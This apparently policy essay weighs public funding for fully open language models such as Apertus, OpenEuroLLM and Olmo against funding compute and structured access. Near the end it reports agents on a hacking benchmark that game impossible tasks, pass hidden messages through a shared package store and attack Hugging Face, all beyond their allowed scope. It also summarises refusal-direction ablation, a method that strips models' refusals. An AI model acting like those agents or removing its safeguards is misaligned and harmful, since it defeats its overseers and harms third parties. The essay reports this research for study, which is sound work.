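OpenEuroLLM is easy to confuse with EuroLLM, an older project that shares some of its work on data. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds EuroLLM, which covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* dates the project's 22-billion-parameter model to December 2025, a year before Prelude. The model's technical report followed in February 2026.

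EuroLLM-22B comes as both a base model and an assistant. *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos et al., 2026) released data and code along with the models, including the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. For the pretraining text, though, the Index refers readers to a list of datasets and versions in the technical report. Another laboratory could use the list to assemble a similar corpus, but it might not be able to tell which passages the model saw or in what order. EuroLLM is therefore better for studying a European assistant now, while Prelude is better for tracing what a model learned during pretraining.

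The project has its own grant of 2 million GPU hours on Jupiter, starting in 2026, to extend the model to speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM*. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build another model, with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The Commission promised to make it "openly available", which could mean releasing only the weights.

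The EU is thus supporting at least three families of general-purpose language models for the same official languages. Some overlap is useful, because researchers can check a finding on models from different teams. But all three need a lot of time on a few public supercomputers, and OpenEuroLLM already says it has too little.

### Who paid for Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The initiative is a collaboration between ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The two universities belong to the ETH Domain, a group of institutions that the Swiss federal government finances. CSCS provided its Alps supercomputer. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* lists Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state,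 as a strategic partner.

This arrangement makes the cost hard to estimate. The partners gave no budget for either version when they announced the second. Much of the money presumably went to salaries and a supercomputer that Switzerland would have paid for anyway. The computing time still had an opportunity cost, since other scientists could have used it.

By the calculation above, the 70-billion-parameter model needed about 6 million GPU hours and the smaller one about 700,000. At the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the two runs together would have cost between $13 million and $14 million, excluding staff, data preparation and trial runs. This estimate assumes that Alps worked about as efficiently as Ai2's cluster, which is reasonable because their processors belong to the same generation. By the same estimate, Switzerland used nearly six times as much computing to pretrain its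 largest model as Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and more than eleven times as much as OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude.

### Design choices that matter for research

Apertus meets the main requirements for a fully open model. The Swiss team published its data and training code, and the European Open Source AI Index lists weights from "many stages" of training for both the base model and the assistant. The team also made some unusual choices about data and training, mostly to satisfy European law and Swiss public values, and each choice affects what researchers can learn from the model.

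Some website owners don't want AI developers to use their text. Most sites can state this in a file that automated crawlers are supposed to read, but developers usually train on web archives going back many years, to before most owners had thought about AI. For *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative applied objections retrospectively, excluding older copies of a site from the corpus if its owner had since opted out.

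This makes it safer for the team to publish the corpus and for others to keep copies of it. BigScience could release only part of BLOOM's training text, which limited what anyone could trace. The drawback is that Apertus was trained on a different selection of the web than a commercial model whose developer ignored such objections or paid for licences. If news publishers object more often than discussion forums do, Apertus's training data will contain relatively less journalism. A researcher who finds an odd claim in Apertus's output can look for its source in the corpus, but a commercial model may make the same claim because of text that the corpus doesn't contain.

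The team also tried to stop the model from memorising its training text. Ordinary pretraining minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts each token:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

If a passage appears often enough in the corpus, this teaches the model to reproduce it word for word. Apertus uses a variant called the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the sum:

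L = −Σ m_t × log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here m_t is 0 for a small share of the tokens and 1 for the rest. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for what follows, but it is not trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, it has to predict each skipped token, and an error usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original. If the method skips one token in 50, a 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens. If the model predicts each one correctly 70% of the time, the chance of it predicting all ten correctly is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

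This works only if the gaps fall in the same places each time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. The program therefore uses a fixed calculation on the tokens just before each token to determine whether to skip it. Copies that differ slightly can still have gaps in different places, so the protection is weaker for text that circulates in many versions.

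Because the corpus is public, outsiders can check whether the method works by picking passages that occur once, ten times or a thousand times and measuring how much of each the model reproduces. However, Apertus is a poor stand-in for ordinary models in a study of memorisation, because its developers deliberately changed how it memorises. Pythia suits such a study better because it was trained in the usual way.

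For the last part of post-training, the Swiss team used a method called quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). Where direct preference optimisation compares pairs of answers, QRPO learns from single answers with scores. It first converts each score into a rank q between 0 and 1, the share of the old model's own answers to the same request that scored lower. It then trains the model towards this target:

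new probability = old probability × e^(q/β) / Z, where Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

β controls how far the model may move, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With raw scores, Z would be almost impossible to compute because it depends on every answer the model could give. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every request, so Z has the simple formula above. When β is 0.5, for example, the best answer's target probability is 2.3 times its old probability, and the worst answer's is less than a third of its old probability.

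To produce the scores, the team drew on a written statement of the values the model should follow, first called the Swiss AI Charter and now the Apertus Charter. Publishing the charter makes the intended behaviour explicit, so researchers can examine whether a failure arose because the model learned the principles badly or because the principles themselves are wrong.

With the checkpoints and data, she could also test how much a principle matters by rewording one article of the charter, scoring the same answers again, repeating the training step and seeing which behaviours change. The charter bears more directly on alignment than any other Swiss design choice.

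### How good the first version was

On general tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model scored close to some open-weight models of similar size. The table compares its accuracy, as recorded in Codesota's *Apertus-70B*, with results for models from Meta and Alibaba. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify which person or thing a word in a sentence refers to.

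| Base model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.0 | 73.8 |

Apertus scored higher than Llama on one test and six points lower on the other, and it scored lower than Qwen 2.5 on both. Qwen 3 32B did as well as Apertus with fewer than half the parameters. Both tests are easy by current standards, and neither measures the long reasoning or programming that newer models are built for. On MMLU, a broader test of academic knowledge, Apertus scored 65.2, which ranks it 57th among the models Codesota lists.

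Users judged Apertus more harshly than its benchmark scores suggested. Within weeks of the launch, some called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* A year later, the models had been downloaded more than 4 million times, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. Download counts are a weak measure, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times. The derivatives are better evidence that other people can build on the model. Singapore's SEA-LION project, for instance, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages without help from the Swiss.

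Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That may be fine for translation and local government, but it matters more to alignment researchers, because some of the behaviours that worry them may appear only in more capable models.

### What Apertus 1.5 changed

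The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it continued pretraining the original models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter one. By the same rule of thumb, updating the larger model took about an eighth of the computing of its original run. Updating a model is much cheaper than training a new one, which matters because these models go out of date so quickly.

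The new models accept text, images and, experimentally, speech. An optional thinking mode lets them reason before they answer. They can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. They are also better at following instructions and using outside software. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, also reports that they adhere more closely to the charter.

Version 1.5 gives researchers a second generation of the same model, so they can study what a known addition to the training does. But the team changed many things at once, so a difference between versions 1.0 and 1.5 could come from the images, the reasoning examples or the new post-training. The two version 1.0 models were also better suited to studying the effect of model size, because both were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. In version 1.5, the small model has been trained on about 19 trillion tokens and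 the large one on about 17 trillion.

Public AI launched version 1.5 without the intermediate checkpoints, benchmark results and technical report, which it promised to release in the following weeks. The report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), appeared in October and compares the 8-billion-parameter model with its predecessor, with EuroLLM-22B and with several open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4. Swissinfo concluded that version 1.5 had narrowed the gap with its rivals but remained weak on some important tasks.

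Outsiders have begun to check the documentation too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded Apertus's summary in *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The summary as a whole scored 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but its general information section scored only 48 for clarity. Even a perfect summary could not replace the data, which researchers can download for Apertus.

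The team has also made Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models, using distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Companies use both techniques to cut costs, but they might weaken a model's safety training. Researchers can test this by comparing the Mini models with the original.

Apertus 2.0 is already in training on thousands of processors at Lugano and should appear in 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Schlag described it as the largest model the team can train on its own machine. It will focus on programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks.

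The Swiss team has had few conversations with real users to draw on for post-training, while big companies have plenty. Since September 2026 the privacy company Proton has offered Apertus 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo, and users who explicitly agree can share their chats with the researchers in anonymised form. The researchers could use these chats to find where the model fails. Training on them could also make the model less open, because people who agree to share a chat with researchers may not want it in a public dataset. If the team trains on chats it can't release, outsiders will no longer be able to inspect all of the model's training data.

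### The three programmes compared

The table compares the two European programmes with OMAI, the American award to Ai2. The funding figures are not directly comparable because OMAI's total includes NVIDIA equipment at an undisclosed valuation, OpenEuroLLM gets its supercomputer time on top of its budget, and Apertus draws on institutions that have many other tasks. The operation counts are estimates for pretraining, assuming six operations per parameter per token, and offer a fairer comparison of what each programme has put into a model so far.

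| | OMAI (United States) | OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Apertus (Switzerland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $152 million over five years: $75 million from the NSF, $77 million from NVIDIA, partly in equipment | €37.4 million over three years, including €20.65 million from the EU | No total announced; ETH Domain institutions and CSCS, with Swisscom as a partner |
| Computing available | A cluster of NVIDIA B300 systems, size not announced | More than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers, after 4.5 million in 2025 | The Alps supercomputer, shared with other users |
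| Largest model so far | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 lists under OMAI but trained on other machines | Prelude, 9 billion parameters | Apertus, 70 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | 5.9 trillion tokens | About 10 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens, plus 2 trillion for version 1.5 |
| Estimated operations | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴, plus 8 × 10²³ for version 1.5 |
| Released | Data, code and checkpoints for every stage, including post-training | Base model, checkpoints, code, logs and most of the data; annealing data and assistant promised | Base models and assistants, checkpoints from many stages, data, code and charter |

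## The case for public funding

Nobody set up these programmes mainly to help alignment researchers, so anyone who wants to defend the spending on alignment grounds has to put the argument together from reasons that supporters gave with other aims in mind. It has five premises:

1. Researchers can answer some questions about alignment only if they have a model's training data and checkpoints.
2. The answers they find on open models also hold for the closed models that people worry about most.
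3. Companies and charities, left to themselves, would release too few fully open models.
4. Public funders can keep such models up to date and supported for as long as researchers need them.
5. The gain to research outweighs the risk of releasing the models, and exceeds what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

All the premises but the last are claims of fact. The need for training data is the easiest to establish, because one good example is enough, and the study of OLMo 2's refusals comes close to being one. Researchers can test whether answers carry over by running the same experiment on an open model and, through structured access, on a closed one. The claim about companies and charities is harder to check, since nobody can observe which models would have appeared without the public money. Whether public funders can sustain a model can be judged from their track record. The last premise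 mixes facts, such as how many studies a model makes possible, with a judgement about how much a small chance of serious misuse should count, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about that judgement.

Several of these premises can also be partly true. Suppose that 200 alignment studies use a publicly funded model, that half of their findings hold for frontier models, and that half of those would have been impossible without the public money:

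200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50

The programme then deserves credit for 50 useful findings. If a critic lowers one of the fractions, the estimated benefit shrinks, and the question becomes whether it is still worth the price.

### The supporters' reasons

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that outsiders shouldn't have to take a developer's word for what a model does. It lists studies for which it says a fully open model "was essential". In one, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. In another, researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins checked whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. "Essential" seems right for the work on test questions, which required the training text. It is less clear for a listed study of demographic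 bias in clinical uses, which used the weights and internal representations as well as the data. Part of that study might have been possible with an open-weight model.

*A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) gives an Ai2 researcher's list of uses for fully open models: tracing behaviour to pretraining data, studying what fine-tuning changes, watching a model gain and lose knowledge during training, developing new architectures and informing policy. Alignment researchers could use the first three, though an open-weight base model is often enough for studying fine-tuning.

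Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, "I see the best Ai2 work as research infrastructure." He argues that publishing a recipe lets many other people ask specific questions about how training works, and that Ai2 could never answer all the interesting ones itself. When he visited a leading university, he writes, many graduate students said they were building on Olmo.

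Lambert also argues for supporting researchers. Academic researchers used to work at the cutting edge of new technologies and could explain them to the public without having a product to sell. As they move to AI companies, the public increasingly has to learn about AI from the firms that profit from it. A government that funds open models for this reason is paying for independent experts as much as for a model, so it would want the money to cover careers as well as GPU hours.

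He acknowledges that Ai2's models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of their size, and that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further behind. This is a problem for the claim that answers carry over to frontier models, because post-training shapes much of the behaviour that alignment researchers study.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, begin their argument with access. They expect open-source AI to achieve less than open-source software did, because a model is of little use without processors to run it, further training, and people to maintain it. They want governments to pay for all of this and public institutions to govern it. One of the four authors, Magnus Sahlgren, works at AI Sweden, which takes part in OpenEuroLLM.

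They respond to calls to regulate companies instead by arguing that rules can curb harm but don't build anything. This argument is stronger for access than for alignment research, because a law requiring companies to show their training data to vetted researchers would let those researchers study frontier models directly instead of a substitute.

Supporters of public funding cite GPS, the internet, the Hubble telescope and CERN in response to concerns that public projects will be slow, wasteful or captured by special interests. These examples show that governments can run such projects well, but a list of successes is weak evidence of how often they do, and the BLOOM project left no permanent organisation behind.

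### Why companies might release too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and the supplier can't keep anyone from using it. A fully open model roughly fits this definition. A thousand laboratories can download Olmo 3 without reducing what is available to others, and under a permissive licence Ai2 can't charge or refuse any of them.

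Markets tend to supply too little of such things. If v₁ is what the model is worth to the first research group, v₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, society gains from building it whenever

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > C

where C is the cost. A single buyer, though, compares C with its own v. Take the rough estimate of $15 million for the computing behind Olmo 3, and imagine 500 groups that would each get $40,000 worth of research out of it. Together they would gain $20 million, so the model is worth building. No group would spend $15 million to gain $40,000, and each does best to wait for somebody else to pay.

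Companies do give away model weights, and they can gain from it when developers build products around their models. Publishing the training data as well attracts few extra customers, helps rivals copy the company's methods and risks copyright lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to researchers who pay nothing. The theory therefore predicts a bigger shortage of fully open models than of open-weight ones, though it allows for some fully open models, such as Pythia.

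Tan and colleagues add a qualification, calling models "impure public goods." They compare them to a free library so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a guide, so only people who can afford the guide can use the books. Language models similarly require racks of processors. If a government pays only for Olmo 3, well-equipped laboratories benefit most.

The same paper gives monthly download figures from Hugging Face for late May 2025: 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Tan and colleagues use these figures to argue, correctly, that well-funded companies train all of the most-used open models, but popularity is the wrong measure of a scientific instrument. Pythia was two years old by then and poor at conversation, yet it drew about 30 times as many downloads as OLMo 2.

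### How much of the work a release passes on

Ai2 has argued that openness makes computing go further, using an estimate that exploration can take 82% of a training effort. That estimate almost certainly comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of Olmo 3's environmental impact. It found that 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU hours behind the whole Olmo 3 family, or 82.2%, went on trial runs, comparisons of data mixes, failures and other development. At $2 an hour, the full 8.34 million hours come to $16.7 million, a little more than the $15 million estimated from the cost of the largest model.

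The table converts their measurements into shares of 100 GPU hours.

| Stage | Final runs | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.4 | 33.5 |
| Midtraining, long-context training and data mixing | 0.7 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Preference training | under 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| Total | 17.8 | 82.2 |

These are Ai2's own numbers. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, is one of the three researchers, and the OMAI award helped pay for the study. However, they wrote it to improve environmental reporting and had no obvious reason to inflate the share. The count leaves out another 4.9 million hours on less powerful processors in Frontier, a Department of Energy supercomputer that Ai2 used to generate training data. Olmo 3 therefore had public support through Frontier, regardless of what OMAI contributed.

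Development's share of the total was lower for Ai2's previous models, though how much lower is unclear. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) puts the impact of development at about 50% of that of training, which would make it a third of the total. The 2026 study cites the same paper as finding that development took half of the total. On either figure, the share has risen because each new stage of training needs its own experiments.

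Outside evidence suggests that the 82% figure is ordinary for the field. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from financial figures that final runs took 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) found from the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the privately funded laboratory Kyutai, that final training took less than 4%, though they warn against generalising from one unusually novel model.

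Suppose a developer spends 100 GPU hours, 18 of them on the final model. If the model is closed, researchers can pay to use it, but they cannot build on any of that work.

Users of an open-weight model get the product of the last 18 of 100 hours. They also benefit indirectly from the experiments in the other 82, which determined how the developer trained the final version, but they can't see which options the developer tried or why it dropped them.

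A fully open release adds the data, code and checkpoints from the 18 hours, and a recipe with the choices that worked best in the other 82. Outsiders learn about the rejected choices only if the developer writes them up or publishes the runs. Ai2 documents many of its experiments, but releasing a fully open final model doesn't by itself share the results of all 82 hours. Some of those hours aren't worth sharing, because a bug in one laboratory's code is of little interest to another. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's computing.

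If Ai2's records spared another developer a quarter of its exploration, they would save it about 20 hours in every 100, more than the whole final run took. A developer with different data and aims might save almost nothing. Denain and Wu looked for such savings by checking whether companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders, spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax appeared to, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Ai2 itself had complete records of OLMo 2 and still spent 82% of its hours exploring for Olmo 3, so the "multiplier effect" it describes is plausible but unmeasured. Any such effect would also help companies racing to catch up with the frontier, which some safety researchers would consider a drawback.

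GPU hours may be the wrong measure of a fully open model's value to alignment researchers. Preference training, the step that weakened OLMo 2's refusals, takes less than 1% of the GPU hours. All of Ai2's preference-training runs for Olmo 3, including the rejected ones, used about 67,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $135,000 at $2 an hour. The final run for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 661 GPU hours, or about $1,300. A university group could afford to repeat that run many times with altered data if it were given the preference data and the starting checkpoint.

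### Evidence from mice and cell lines

Biologists have shared expensive research materials for decades, and economists have measured what happens when access gets easier. The best-known study concerns genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them: Cre-lox, which lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco, which produces mice prone to cancer. Academics had to negotiate costly licences and report to DuPont every year. After the company signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1998 and 1999, researchers instead filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

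The agreements didn't cover mice made in other ways, such as the common "knock-out" method, so these could serve as a comparison group. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them, and counted how often later articles cited those. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change for the affected mice) − (change for the other mice)

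If citations to the affected articles rose from 10 to 12 a year while citations to the others fell from 10 to 9, the estimated effect would be 3. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that changed citations to both groups by the same amount, such as a general rise in biomedical publishing. In the working version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) reported that about a tenth of the articles described affected mice and that researchers in the field had expected neither the timing nor the scope of the agreements.

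Citations to the affected articles rose significantly, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had never cited work on that mouse. The new work appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that nobody had previously attached to the mouse. Scientists also kept creating new Cre-lox and Onco mice, even though the patents had become less valuable. Supporters of open models hope for the same pattern, with newcomers asking questions that the original makers hadn't thought of. However, some of those researchers may have switched from knock-out mice, which would raise one group's citations, lower the other's, and make the gain to science look larger than it was.

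In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) studied biological resource centres, public or non-profit collections that check, store and distribute cell lines, microbes and DNA. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC). Important materials are more likely to end up in a good collection, so the collection would look useful even if it did nothing. To avoid this bias, they looked at materials that moved to ATCC from smaller collections for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. They compared 108 articles about those materials with 108 similar articles, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*.

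After the move, articles drew 57% to 135% more citations than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. Articles in lesser-known journals gained more than those in leading ones (116% against 70%), perhaps because a certified sample reassured readers who would have doubted the result. The two economists roughly estimate that the centres cut the cost per citation by a factor of ten.

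Furman and Stern also explain why scientists don't arrange this among themselves. A laboratory gains little from checking samples and sending them to its rivals, and a commercial supplier stocks what sells now. During the 1970s, dozens of widely used cell lines turned out to be contaminated with one vigorous line, HeLa, which cast doubt on years of cancer research. Laboratories wanted clean samples, but none had much reason to pay for them on its own. Most countries now have a national collection that relies mainly on government money, which sets a precedent for publicly funding this kind of resource.

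The comparison with language models has limits, most seriously that a model is more likely to lose value with age than to gain it. In an early version of their study, Furman and Stern (2006) reported that the benefit of a deposit grew with time. Scientists found the microbe *Thermus aquaticus* in a Yellowstone hot spring in the late 1960s, and ATCC kept a sample even though nobody had a practical use for it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, and won a Nobel Prize.

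A model's yearly cost depends on how long it stays useful. Olmo 3's $16.7 million of computing would come to about $1.1 million a year over 15 years, but more than $8 million a year over two, and the funder would soon have to pay for a replacement. Pythia's downloads suggest that a model stays useful longer for some purposes than for others. Researchers can use an old model to study how models memorise text, but they need a newer one to study agents that work unsupervised for hours.

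Another difference is that the mice and cell lines already existed. DuPont's agreements and ATCC's deposits made them easier to get, at little cost, whereas OMAI and OpenEuroLLM pay mostly to make something new. The biological studies therefore give stronger support to paying companies to release the data and checkpoints of models they have already trained, which few governments have tried. Companies might refuse or ask too much, but the materials would come from models that people actually used.

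The resource-centre study suggests that a funder could judge its own programme by counting the studies that needed a model's data or checkpoints and dividing the cost by that number. With computing costs of $16.7 million, the result would be $167,000 per study for 100 studies and under $17,000 for 1,000. The funder could then compare this figure with what it pays for research through ordinary grants.

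### The case governments make more often

Politicians and agencies usually give other reasons, mainly sovereignty, which AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) cites along with competitiveness. "Sovereignty" here means that a country can keep using, inspecting and changing an AI system even if a foreign company raises its prices, withdraws the product or falls out with the country's government. Language is another reason. Companies have less reason to serve Icelandic speakers well than English speakers, and Sweden built an earlier public model, GPT-SW3, partly because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish, according to Tan and colleagues.

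Americans make a similar case about China. Ai2 says that researchers in the United States increasingly depend on capable open models from abroad and should have domestic ones they can inspect and run themselves. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank focuses more on business, arguing that most AI applications will run on open models because they are much cheaper. He cites Lindy, an AI assistant company that replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a model from China's DeepSeek.

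The canton of Ticino, in southern Switzerland, is a practical example. It is one of only two cantons with Italian as an official language, so its officials do a lot of translation, often of confidential documents. They are allowed to use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove sensitive details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, built a replacement by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on translation data, finishing with human translations and feedback. The canton runs the model in its own data centre. In the company's tests, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 90% to 94%. The untuned 70-billion-parameter version scored 92%, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. About 100 employees were to try the model first.

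Ticino would have gained most of these benefits from any good open-weight model. Confidentiality depends on where the model runs, and fine-tuning needs only the weights. Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. But Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, said full openness was an important reason for switching. He felt that a public administration should use ethical software, and believed that Apertus had learned only from text released for AI training. The Swiss team's opt-out rule was less strict, since it could include text whose owners had not stated a preference. Anyone can check what the training data contains because the corpus is public.

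The usual government case supports open weights more clearly than fully open models. Frank says that most users don't need to reproduce a model to get the benefits of cost, control and customisation. If sovereignty were the only aim, a government would not need to publish trillions of tokens of training text.

Still, the two purposes overlap. A public body that has to show where its training text came from will keep the records that an alignment researcher needs. Officials who use a model every day will defend its funding when budgets are tight. Work on languages can also raise alignment questions. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM have built a dataset by machine-translating good English text into languages including Swedish, Icelandic and Hungarian, to make up for the shortage of original writing. A model trained on it might pick up American assumptions from the translated text, and researchers who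 have the dataset can check whether it did.

In other respects, the purposes call for different spending. Under the public-goods argument, one well-documented family of models, paid for once, can serve every researcher in the world, while sovereignty requires each country or bloc to have its own. Supporters of sovereignty also want the most capable model the budget will buy, as OMAI's scientific users do. AI Sweden plans to focus the project's post-training on long documents, following instructions, reasoning and the use of outside software. Those are sensible priorities for a product, but a researcher studying refusals would also want the rejected versions. At Ai2's scale, the computing for all the preference-training experiments cost less than 1% of the total, so a funder could require the release of those versions as a condition of the grant without taking much from the translators.

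## The case for spending the money on access and computing instead

A critic can accept that fully open models are a public good and still think alignment researchers need other things more. Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin already exist, and companies give away the weights of many stronger models. On this view, researchers have plenty of open models but lack processors to run them, salaries for the people who do the experiments, and access to the closed systems that worry them most. A government would then help them more by funding those needs than by paying for another open model.

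Tan and colleagues want governments to fund models as well, but one of their points supports spending on access and computing. They point out that funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for inference, the running of a finished model.

### How far weights alone go

The simplest alternative is to hand out GPU hours and let researchers choose what to study. The American government does some of this through NAIRR, which the NSF made permanent in September 2026, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Many researchers would presumably choose an open-weight model from a company, since those are the strongest models they can download. They would have to work without the training data, but some of the best-known recent findings in alignment research came from this kind of work.

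In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

This gives a direction in the space of activations. To test whether it mattered, they removed it from every activation a while the model was running:

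a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models then answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. When the team added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. So the direction was a cause of refusal and not just something that accompanied it, and nobody needed the training data to find that out.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Both models then gave some alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the same kind of behaviour in a model with only half a billion parameters, which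 a student could run on a laptop.

The second finding is about the effect of training data, but it didn't require a fully open model because the researchers supplied the data that caused the change. With open weights, a researcher can train the model on data suspected of causing a behavior and see what happens. Finding a cause in the developer's own training data still requires access to that data, as it did for OLMo 2's refusals.

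### A shared service for looking inside models

Experiments like these get harder as models grow. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the combined memory of ten of the H100 processors that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models on researchers' behalf. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to set it up. As NDIF explains, a researcher uses the NNsight software library to specify which activations to read or change, and the service runs the computation on a copy of the model that many users share. With NDIF, she could repeat the refusal experiment on a model more than five times as large as any that Arditi and colleagues used.

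The full cost is more than the $9 million. According to NDIF, its computing comes from Delta, a University of Illinois machine that the NSF funds separately. In 2024 the agency awarded another $9.8 million for Delta and its newer companion, DeltaAI (NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*), though other scientists use those machines too.

NDIF meets the definition of research infrastructure in one way that a model can't, because it doesn't have to become outdated along with the models it runs. Its operators can load a better open-weight model when one comes out, though they may be slow to do so. The largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises is still Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The service also depends on others to release model weights, and the companies with the most capable models don't release theirs.

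### What only a company's own records can show

Structured access is the way to study companies' most capable internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), this included the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task, which companies often hide from customers.

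Such access has led to both favorable and critical conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using material that Anthropic hadn't published, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim.

The best example of a question that researchers could not have answered by studying an open model comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into software through a particular flaw. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face instead. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why.

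METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, all provided by OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. By ExploitGym's own estimate, 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents joined the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

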